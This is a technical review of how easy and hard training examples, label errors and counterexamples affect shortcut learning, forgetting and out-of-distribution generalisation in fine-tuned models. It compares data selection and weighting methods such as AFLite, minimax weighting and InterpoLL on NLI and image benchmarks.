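A similar failure occurs in reinforcement learning, where the cause is clearer. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. The model wrote five answers to each problem, and training made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the five. On networks with ten branches of ten nodes, every answer scored zero, so none was above average and the model had nothing to learn from. Three methods designed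 for scarce rewards also failed.

Mixing in an equal number of problems with five branches of five nodes solved this, and the model reached about 85% on the ten-branch problems. But easy problems that a narrow trick could solve did not help. When the easy networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it looked up the answer in the list of connections. Either way, it solved the easy half of the mixture but never the hard half. Training on all four types together worked, so it wasn't necessary to know in advance which easy problems were useful.

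This can't be exactly what happened on WinoGrande, because in ordinary fine-tuning the recorded label provides a gradient even when the model is wrong every time.

### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

A wrong label can make an easy example look hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training puzzles, chosen from the easy-to-learn region, where the original labels were probably right. They then retrained the model and drew a new data map. The flipped puzzles had much lower confidence than before, and some also had higher variability.

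They next trained a simple classifier to tell flipped puzzles from clean ones using only confidence. It made no errors on a balanced test set, while a classifier that used variability instead reached an F1 of only 70%. On the original datasets, the confidence classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande puzzles and about 15,000 of 500,000 SNLI pairs. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels more thoroughly, which may explain the difference.

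Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples, without seeing the original labels, to check whether the flagged labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Flagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |

The hardest SNLI pairs are poor training material, but they are only a small part of the data classed as hard in other experiments. The flagged pairs make up about 3% of SNLI, or roughly a twelfth of its lowest-confidence third. That would explain how a model trained on this third could still outperform one trained on a random third when tested on NLI Diagnostics.

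The detector probably also misses more bad labels than it finds. If the percentages held across the dataset, about 11,000 flagged pairs and 19,000 unflagged pairs would be wrong or ambiguous. The second figure is very rough because it is based on just two pairs in a sample of 50 (4%). Removing the flagged puzzles from WinoGrande made little difference to accuracy, which is unsurprising because there were so few of them.

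Cleaning a dataset by removing low-confidence examples can remove counterexamples as well as mislabelled ones, because both have low confidence. The two-feature logistic regression shows how similar they can look. Suppose an ordinary example has the wrong recorded label and is left out of training so that it does not affect the weights. Both of its features point away from the recorded label, while only the spurious feature points away from a counterexample's label.

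| Training steps | Probability of the recorded label: counterexample | Probability of the recorded label: wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

After one training step, a counterexample and a mislabelled example are hard to tell apart, but with more training the counterexample's score recovers while the mislabelled example's score does not. A filter that uses scores from early in training therefore risks removing the counterexamples along with the errors. Scoring later helps only up to a point, because a real network can eventually memorise wrong labels too.

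Genuine disagreement among annotators is another reason for low confidence. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators relabel 500 MultiNLI pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

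In one pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost only 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators initially used all three labels, but only "neutral" remained, because the premise gives no upper limit. Many other pairs kept more than one label, and the average was 1.5 per pair. Error detectors based on data maps did much worse than GPT-4 or people at separating errors from legitimate alternatives. These pairs were an unusually tough test because earlier annotators had disagreed on all of them.

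The harm from wrong labels also depends on the amount of data. In image experiments on CIFAR-10, *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that dropping the hardest examples helped when the researchers discarded 60% of the dataset, but not when they discarded 50%.

### Larger gradients and forgetting

Even a correctly labelled hard example can do harm if learning it disturbs the model's other knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from models that take both pictures and text, which Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*. They had a model answer each training item eight times and called the item easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on equal numbers of items from each group. The table shows how accurately a 7-billion-parameter model named objects.

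| Further training | Ordinary photographs (ID) | Artistic renditions (OOD) | Photographs that fool classifiers (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy items | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium items | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard items | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on hard items improved ID accuracy as much as training on medium ones, but it lowered accuracy on the artistic renditions by 14 points. Hard items made up only 13.5% of the full training set. Leaving them out raised OOD accuracy from 49.6% to 55.9% on the renditions and from 39.1% to 44.6% on the other test, while ID accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Compared with a training set that had no hard items, one with just 5% lowered accuracy on the two OOD tests by 3.7 and 2.5 points. The effect was much weaker when the task was to locate a described object in a picture.

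Unlike in the NLI results, training only on easy examples did not hurt OOD performance here. This is probably because the model could already name most of the objects, whereas RoBERTa has to learn what the NLI labels mean from the fine-tuning data. The OOD tests here therefore largely measured whether the model kept its existing ability. Unlike HANS, neither test targets a shortcut known to work in the training data.

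Lu and colleagues also found that hard items produced larger gradients throughout training, and they suggest that these items dominate the changes to the weights. The same happens in the logistic regression, where after 100 steps the mislabelled example would produce a gradient about 40 times as large as an ordinary example's.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, connect gradient size to forgetting. Let *η* be the learning rate and *L* the loss on the current batch of training examples. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they prove that for one step of gradient descent

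rise in loss on old tasks ≤ *C*₁*η*√*L* + *C*₂*η*²*L*

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that depend on the network. A step can only disturb old knowledge as far as it moves the weights, and it moves them by the learning rate times the gradient. The gradient in turn depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the recorded answers, which √*L* limits. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01, and the main term of the bound is about 15 times smaller.

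This is an upper limit, so a high loss allows forgetting but doesn't guarantee it. The proof is also for plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradients.

If hard examples cause forgetting, giving them less weight should reduce it. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, calculate the loss *ℓᵢ* of the pretrained model on each new training example, then multiply that example's loss during fine-tuning by

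*wᵢ* = exp(−*ℓᵢ* / median loss)

An example with a loss near zero gets a weight of almost 1, one at the median loss gets 0.37 and one at three times the median gets 0.05. These weights stay fixed throughout fine-tuning. The idea is that the pretrained model already does well on the low-loss examples, so training on them should not move its parameters far from their original values.

They tested this on text by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 395,000 mathematics problems.

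| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| Fine-tuning with more weight on easy examples | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |

The weighted model kept nearly all of its programming ability and lost less than a point on the new task. The loss on new tasks was larger for an image classifier. After fine-tuning on six new datasets, its accuracy on its original task fell from 79.0% to 36.9% with ordinary training and only to 76.1% with weighting, but weighting lowered its performance on the new datasets by 5.5 points.

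Weighting training towards easy examples works less well when the hard examples contain what the model needs to learn. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors, which it could not have learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about these authors from 53.5% to 83.5% and lowered the average score on four general tests by 9.6 points. Weighting towards easy examples raised accuracy to 77.5% and lowered the general score by 8.0 points. Llama 3 8B learned less and forgot more with this weighting than with ordinary fine-tuning.

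Their remedy keeps every example at full weight but takes smaller steps when the loss *L* is high, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√*L*. With this method, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% and lost nothing on average. Since smaller steps were enough, this suggests that the hard examples themselves were not the problem. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) similarly argues that much of the forgetting blamed on fine-tuning comes from tuning it for the last small gains on the new task.

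None of these text experiments tested for shortcuts, and weighting towards easy examples could make a shortcut worse. Fazla and Hashemi use almost the same formula to deliberately train a biased model, but they recalculate the weights after every epoch. As the model picks up the spurious feature, the examples it solves gain weight, which makes it rely on the feature even more. Weights fixed before fine-tuning avoid this feedback, although they could still favour any shortcut the pretrained model already uses.

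### Hard examples that carry the shortcut

Hard examples may do the most to teach a model a shortcut, even though the shortcut explanation links spurious features with easy ones. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this on MultiNLI. They removed every training example with a negation word so that negation could not affect their difficulty ranking, then ranked the remaining 191,504 by a BERT model's errors after five epochs. They then added "never" to the end of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest contradictions and trained a new model.

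To measure reliance on the new cue, they added "never" to neutral and entailed test pairs and recorded the model's accuracy on whichever group it did worse on. Accuracy was 67.4% when no training example contained "never", 55.2% when the 100 easiest contradictions did, and 1.0% when the 100 hardest did, though those 100 pairs were only 0.05% of the training set.

A similar experiment on images gave the same contrast. Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures from one class, then tested the network on pictures of another class with the same line. When the marked training pictures were the hardest ones, the network misclassified almost all the test pictures. When they were the easiest, the network relied on the line at first but later stopped, and by the end of training it made almost none of these errors.

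The size of the gradient can explain this, because a new cue reduces the loss most on examples where the core feature is weak. Suppose the logistic regression already has a weight of 5 on the core feature and zero on the cue. In an example where the core feature has a size of 2, the margin is 10 and using the cue would barely reduce the loss. If the size is only 0.1, the margin is 0.5, and the example increases the weight on the cue about 8,000 times as strongly.

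Wrong labels could account for much of the MultiNLI result. The 100 hardest contradictions out of 57,498 are an extreme group, and if MultiNLI resembles SNLI, many of them are not contradictions. In those pairs the core feature points to a different label, so only "never" would fit the recorded label. The experiment would then show how a model comes to rely on a cue attached to label errors, which is a narrower finding than one about difficult sentences. Mulchandani and Kim also conclude that examples with an easy core feature do not contribute to the reliance on "never", but a fall from 67.4% to 55.2% is not negligible.

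Experiments that remove training examples also suggest that hard ones can do harm. When a network was trained on celebrity photographs in which only men wore glasses, removing the hardest tenth of the photographs of men with glasses greatly reduced its reliance on glasses. Removing the easiest 97% of them did not help. On ordinary MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest of the examples that fit the negation shortcut, which required knowing which examples contained negation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. *Better than Balancing* independently reports that a few training examples cause much of a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, and that removing them reduces it.

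These results are consistent with the finding that examples with a spurious feature tend to be easy. In MultiNLI, almost half of the examples with the spurious feature were in the easiest quarter of the data, and only 15% were in the hardest quarter. But the pattern depends on how strong the feature is. In the photographs with glasses, where the spurious feature was weaker, examples with it were spread evenly from easy to hard.

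Most examples that fit a strong shortcut are easy, but each hard one may contribute far more to a model learning that shortcut than each easy one does. Fazla and Hashemi cite this result as a reason to score the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately.

Keeping only easy examples therefore removes both the counterexamples that would correct a shortcut and the hard examples that teach it most strongly. The balance between these opposing effects could explain why, in Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments, training on the easiest 40% lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but raised it on celebrity photographs.

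## Choosing and weighting training data to avoid the effect

Easy examples include few counterexamples, and hard ones include many wrong labels. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give counterexamples more influence without listing the spurious features beforehand. Most of their methods use a weak or deliberately biased model. Researchers assume that such a model learns the shortcuts and little else, so the examples it gets wrong are mostly counterexamples.

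### Deleting the most predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the dataset (for WinoGrande, 6,000 of 53,000 puzzles), then discard that part.
2. Use this model to turn every remaining example into a vector. The vectors stay fixed from then on.
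3. Fit many linear classifiers, each on a different random subset of the vectors, and let each one predict the labels of the examples outside its subset.
4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right, and delete the examples with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on what is left.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models judge the order of events, uses a simpler version that fits 20 logistic regressions. Each example's score is the share of classifiers trained without it that label it correctly, and the filter deletes every example that scores above 0.8. For instance, if 12 of the 20 classifiers train without an example and 11 of them label it correctly, it scores 0.92 and the filter deletes it.

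Le Bras et al. (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, report that models trained on filtered data generalise better to out-of-distribution tasks. They note that, unlike earlier NLI methods, their filter also caught examples with spurious features that nobody had identified beforehand. On SNLI, filtering cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. This drop shows how much harder the benchmark became, but it is little evidence of whether training on the filtered data helps.

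AFLite treats any example a linear classifier can solve as containing an artefact. But the classifier's input vectors come from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task, so they can also encode the core feature. The filter would probably delete the SNLI pair about a girl examining a rock and two men drafting a speech, even if its wording contained no artefact.

Filtering can also concentrate label errors, because a linear classifier will usually get a mislabelled example wrong. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and a filter deletes two-thirds of the data but none of the mislabelled examples, the share of wrong labels rises to 15%. People still did well on the filtered SNLI, so the problem was probably less severe there.

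### A second round on forgotten examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, keep the whole dataset and add a second round of training. They train a weak model for five epochs and flag every example that it never classifies correctly, or classifies correctly and later misclassifies. Then they fine-tune BERT for three epochs on all the data and for three more, at a lower learning rate, on the flagged examples alone.

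The simplest weak model represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, so it cannot use word order. It scored 64.0% on MultiNLI and forgot or never learned 16% of the training examples, compared with 5% for BERT.

| Examples in the second round | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| 17,748 forgotten by BERT | 83.0 | 68.9 |
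| 63,390 forgotten by the word-average model | 83.1 | 70.5 |

The random control rules out extra training as the cause of the gain on HANS. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that the weak model's list worked better than BERT's own because a weak model memorises less, so its failures better represent the counterexamples.

Among the examples that the word-average model forgot, entailed pairs share fewer words than other pairs do. A second round of training on these examples could therefore help simply by teaching BERT the opposite shortcut, which would cancel part of the original one. In that case, accuracy on the entailed half of HANS should fall sharply. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report that it suffered less than under rival methods, so the opposite shortcut probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The first round is also essential, because models trained only on forgotten examples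 did poorly.

### Raising the weight of high-loss examples

A list of forgotten examples stays fixed and treats every example on it alike. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, instead update a weight for each example throughout training. A small auxiliary network sets the weights, and the two networks train against each other:

min over *θ*, max over *φ*, of Σ *wᵢ*(*φ*) · *ℓᵢ*(*θ*)

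Here *θ* stands for the parameters of the main model, *ℓᵢ* for its loss on example *i*, *φ* for the parameters of the auxiliary network and *wᵢ* for the weight the auxiliary network gives that example. Each step adjusts the main model to lower the weighted loss, then adjusts the auxiliary network to raise it. The auxiliary network can raise the weighted loss only by moving weight to the kinds of example where the main model does badly.

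Korakakis and Vlachos first train the main model normally for three epochs, so that it learns the shortcuts and has higher losses on the counterexamples. The gain on HANS shrank when this stage was much shorter or longer. They also scale the weights to average 1 in each batch and then add 1 to each, so every example gets at least half the average weight.

| Training | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
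|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 62.6 | 90.8 | 36.0 |
| Minimax | 83.6 | 72.8 | 87.9 | 53.7 |
| Minimax without the added 1 | 80.1 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 |
| Minimax with the weights reversed | 84.3 | 59.6 | 90.6 | 31.2 |

Reversing the weights gives the clearest evidence of the effect of easy data. The model still trained on every example, but the easy ones counted for more, and accuracy fell on both challenge sets while in-distribution accuracy hardly changed. Letting the weights of easy examples fall to zero, however, lowered accuracy on all four tests.

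High loss can also mean a wrong label, as Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge. One of the examples with the largest weights was a useful counterexample, in which "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" contradicts "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Another highly weighted example paired the premise "Some people do I know" with the hypothesis "I do know some people". The dataset labels this pair neutral, though most readers would surely call it an entailment.

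### Softening the labels of shortcut-heavy examples

Du and colleagues, whose shortcut score combines the words that influence a model with how early it settles on them, leave the weights alone and change the training targets. They first fine-tune a teacher model in the ordinary way. If *pₖ* is the teacher's probability for label *k* and *b* is the example's shortcut score, from 0 to 1, the softened target is

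*sₖ* = *pₖ*^(1 − *b*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1 − *b*)

A new model of the same design then trains on a mixture of 80% softened target and 20% recorded label. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and the first label is correct.

| Shortcut score | Softened target for the right label | Target after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

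Training targets can be softened for examples with high shortcut scores, so that the right label keeps the highest probability but the model is no longer trained to be certain of it. With BERT, this raised accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0% and left MultiNLI accuracy almost unchanged (84.2% to 84.4%). For a model that had learned to answer "entailment" whenever it saw an unusual quotation mark, softening raised accuracy on contradictions containing that mark from 0% to 30.5%, so the model still mostly followed the shortcut.

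General softening of the targets may account for much of the gain on HANS. When Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut scores to examples at random, HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, a rise more than half as large as the full gain. On a set of harder MultiNLI pairs, however, the real scores raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.1%, while the random ones lowered it to 73.7%.

### Blending in the counterexamples

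InterpoLL, short for interpolated learning, changes what the model's final layer receives. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, train a very small BERT and treat the examples it misclassifies as counterexamples. Whenever the main model trains on one of the other examples, *xᵢ*, they pick a random counterexample *xⱼ* with the same label and blend the model's internal representations of the two:

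*z* = (1 − *λ*) *f*(*xᵢ*) + *λ* *f*(*xⱼ*)

They draw *λ* at random between 0 and 0.5, so the original example always dominates, and the label stays the same.

The two-feature logistic regression shows why this could work. An ordinary positive example has a core feature of 0.5 and a spurious feature of 1, while a positive counterexample has 0.5 and −1. Blending them with *λ* at 0.25 halves the spurious feature to 0.5 and leaves the core feature at 0.5. A mislabelled partner is less useful because both of its features have the wrong sign. The blend then has a core feature of 0.25 and a spurious feature of 0.5, the same ratio as in the ordinary example. In a real model, the two features may not separate this neatly.

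The next table compares the methods using BERT-base as the model. Each cell shows accuracy after ordinary training, then accuracy with the method. The baselines come from separate studies, so the changes in accuracy are more comparable than the final scores.

| Method | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round on forgotten examples | 84.4 → 83.1 | 62.9 → 70.5 | 90.9 → 89.0 | 34.5 → 48.8 |
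| Minimax weights | 84.4 → 83.6 | 62.6 → 72.8 | 90.8 → 87.9 | 36.0 → 53.7 |
| Softened labels | 84.2 → 84.4 | 52.2 → 58.0 | not tested | not tested |
| InterpoLL | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 90.2 → 89.8 | 33.8 → 56.9 |

InterpoLL gained the most on both challenge sets, with little loss of ID accuracy. It also helped larger models, including a 3-billion-parameter T5, whose HANS score rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. Still, 56.9% on PAWS is only a little above the 50% that guessing would give.

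HANS and PAWS both test whether a model relies on word overlap, so any method that weakens this reliance improves scores on them. On the more ordinary OOD tests in GLUE-X, Korakakis and colleagues found that InterpoLL raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4%, while minimax weights raised it only to 69.9%.

### Scoring the two kinds of feature separately

A single difficulty score can't distinguish a counterexample from an example whose core feature is hard to detect. Fazla and Hashemi proved that early losses can mainly reflect the spurious feature. To separate these two kinds of example, they train two networks and take a score from each.

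The first network is deliberately biased by giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples with the lowest loss. An example's spurious score is this network's average loss on it over the epochs. The biased network is then frozen, and a core network is trained with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its outputs before the loss is calculated. If the biased network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the core network has little to learn from that example. If the probability is 0.1, the gradient for the right label's output is initially nine times as large. An example's core score is the core network's average loss on it.

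To choose a subset, Fazla and Hashemi cluster the examples by how the biased network's loss changes during training. They first select the high-loss cluster, which should contain most of the counterexamples, then fill the remaining places with examples that fit the shortcut. For a large subset, they choose those with the easiest core features, because a hard core feature combined with an easy spurious one teaches the shortcut most strongly. For a small subset, that rule would leave too little variety, so they sample across all levels of core difficulty.

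They tested the method on four image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of them, Waterbirds and MetaShift.

| Training data | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Random tenth | 62.2 | 66.0 |
| Easiest tenth (EL2N) | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| Hardest tenth (EL2N) | 88.1 | 35.2 |
| Tenth chosen with both scores | 91.9 | 79.4 |

Training on the easiest tenth of the examples gave worse results than training on a random tenth on both datasets, while training on the hardest tenth worked very well on one and very badly on the other. Scoring the features separately avoided that risk, although it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.0% to 92.8%. Fazla and Hashemi report no experiments on text. The two scores may be harder to separate there, because the same word can be both a spurious cue and part of a sentence's meaning, whereas a bird and its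 background occupy different parts of a picture.

### Fine-tuning larger language models

People who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface can't change the loss or the weights, only the data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey and colleagues tested what these users can achieve. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested it on SNLI and 11 OOD sets. They called an OOD set hard if the fine-tuned model scored below 70% on it. The six hard sets include ANLI and WANLI, and the five standard ones include MultiNLI.

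| Model | SNLI (ID) | Hard OOD sets | Standard OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised in-distribution accuracy by 7.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 10.2 for Gemini, but lowered accuracy on the hard sets by 5.1 and 11.0 points respectively. Part of that loss may come from the way the models answered, since the prompted models saw three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same on the hard sets whether it was trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 SNLI pairs. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini still scored far higher than RoBERTa-large on the hard sets, with less than 2% of its training data.

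Stacey and colleagues then kept the training set at 10,000 pairs but replaced up to 15% of it, removing pairs at random and balancing the labels. They tried four ways of finding harder replacements:

- **Uncertain pairs**, on which the fine-tuned model spread its probability most evenly over the three labels.
- **Misclassified pairs**, which the fine-tuned model got wrong.
- **Pairs rated difficult**, to which GPT-4o-mini gave high scores when asked to rate difficulty from 1 to 10.
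- **Combined hypotheses**, made by joining three hypotheses for the same premise. The result is a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise, an entailment if every part follows from it and neutral otherwise.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs on a wide range of subjects. Some had a one-sentence premise and a simple hypothesis, while others had a four-sentence premise and a hypothesis that depended on several parts of it. They kept a pair only if the model gave it the same label eight times out of eight. For most of the methods, one of the researchers also read 50 pairs and counted the labels that seemed wrong.

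| Replacements | SNLI (ID) | Hard OOD sets | Standard OOD sets | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4% |
| Random pairs | 92.6 | 59.5 | 79.2 | not checked |
| Uncertain | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24% |
| Misclassified | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54% |
| Rated difficult | 92.7 | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16% |
| Combined hypotheses | 92.6 | 60.8 | 78.9 | not checked |
| Generated, short and simple | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 | 4% |
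| Generated, long and complex | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 | 12% |

Uncertain pairs gave the largest gain on the hard sets, 1.45 points, but this was not statistically significant with five random seeds. With 20 seeds, the gain was significant but smaller, at 0.94 points.

Most of that smaller gain came from one test, a set of questions about cause and effect. In one example, the premise is that an item was packaged in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis is that "It was fragile" is a more likely cause than "It was small". Accuracy on this test rose from 56.5% to 60.9%, while the average gain on the other five hard sets was about 0.2 points. When the training data came from MultiNLI, the gain from uncertain pairs was broader, at about two points on each of four hard sets.

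Choosing misclassified pairs brought no gain, probably because more than half of those inspected had wrong labels. Choosing pairs the model is uncertain about avoids many of these errors, because it leaves out pairs whose wrong labels the model confidently rejects. But limiting the choice to uncertain pairs that the model had classified correctly removed the gain on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues presume that the remaining pairs were too simple. Helpful pairs and mislabelled pairs evidently overlap, so no simple filter separates them.

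Adding more uncertain pairs did not help on the hard sets either. Accuracy on those sets fell to 59.4% when uncertain pairs made up 30% of the training set and was 60.2% at 45%. Accuracy on the standard sets kept rising, to 81.3%.

The short generated pairs had the opposite effect from the uncertain ones. They were slightly easier than SNLI's pairs, and they raised accuracy on the standard sets by 3.7 points but lowered it on the hard sets by 0.8. This is a clear case of easy data helping out-of-distribution generalisation, probably because the short pairs covered more varied subjects than SNLI, which consists almost entirely of photo captions. When the training data came from MultiNLI, which already covers several genres, the short pairs made no difference on the standard sets.

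Training on long, complex pairs improved results on both kinds of test, but only with the label check. Without it, accuracy on the hard sets was 58.6% instead of 60.9%. The same method raised Gemini's score on the hard sets from 65.9% to 68.7%, but lowered the score of a third model, Command R, from 59.5% to 58.2%.

None of these changes raised the fine-tuned models to the level of the prompted models on the hard sets. The best fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini still scored 3.7 points lower, and the best fine-tuned Gemini scored 8.1 points lower.

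### Shortcuts that survive debiasing

A higher score on HANS may mean only that a model has switched from one shortcut to another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, using six datasets in which they controlled every spurious feature. Each dataset had two planted cues and a core feature that always indicated the right label. They debiased BERT against one cue and treated the other as hidden.

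Reliance on a cue is the fraction of the model's answers that agreed with it, where 0.5 means no reliance. The table shows results for three of the tasks, before and after training with less weight on examples that the targeted cue solves. Accuracy is for test items with neither cue.

| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which list starts with the larger number? | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
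| Are two words synonyms or antonyms? | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

The weighting completely removed the targeted cue's influence, but on the two language tasks BERT then followed the hidden cue every time and became no better at the task itself. A challenge set for the targeted cue would have made the weighting look successful. DeBERTa-large also switched from the targeted cue to the hidden one.

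Ravichander and colleagues next removed the hidden cue, so that debiasing addressed every planted shortcut. Accuracy on the number task rose from 86.7% to 95.5%, but accuracy on the pronoun task stayed near chance, at 52.8% with the best of three methods. Even when debiasing removes a shortcut, the model must still be able to learn the correct solution. This limit depends on the model and the data, since RoBERTa-large can learn to solve most of the similar puzzles in WinoGrande.

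These datasets are simpler than real ones, and the planted cues were unusually reliable. Still, the results undermine the claim that a method removes all shortcuts if it doesn't need a list of them, because a weak model reveals only the shortcuts it learns. In the same experiments, as biased examples became more common, deleting them lost more accuracy than weighting them, because deletion left fewer examples to train on. When Ravichander and colleagues added label errors, deletion also led to the heaviest reliance on the hidden cue.

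### Practical choices

Anyone with access to a capable language model should test it with prompting alone before fine-tuning it. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning worked better on inputs similar to the training data, but prompting worked better on hard inputs from other distributions.

If fine-tuning is necessary, it makes sense to look for counterexamples before choosing a method. A weak model's errors are a good place to start, but someone has to read a sample of them, given the 54% error rate among misclassified pairs. If the dataset has no counterexamples, weighting and blending methods cannot create them. Reif and Schwartz's attempts to debias models on such data recovered almost nothing, so the remedy is to write or collect new examples.

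If the dataset has counterexamples, giving them more weight is safer than deleting easy data. Stacey and colleagues also tried removing the pairs the model was most certain of, which gave 60.7% on the hard sets, compared with 61.1% when they removed random pairs. When they replaced only a small part of the data, the choice of which pairs to add mattered much more than which to remove.

Repeating hard examples is the simplest form of weighting. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) used a tiny language model to identify about 38% of the training examples as hard, based on how their losses changed. Duplicating those examples gave larger models the best generalisation, while duplicating the same number of easy examples made performance worse. Plain copies also worked better than generated variants of the hard examples. Copying makes sense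 only once the labels are reliable, because it also duplicates any labelling errors.

The choice should also depend on how the new inputs differ from the training data. For new subjects at a similar level of difficulty, varied and correctly labelled examples are a better choice than hard ones. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), which fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on question-answering data, likewise argues that coverage matters more than difficulty. For inputs that need more complex inferences, uncertain or deliberately complex examples are worth trying, in small numbers at first.

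Any method of choosing or weighting training data needs to beat a random subset of the same size over several seeds, on both an ordinary OOD set and a challenge set. Many of the gains from choosing data are only a point or two, and HANS scores can vary by more than that between runs of the same model.
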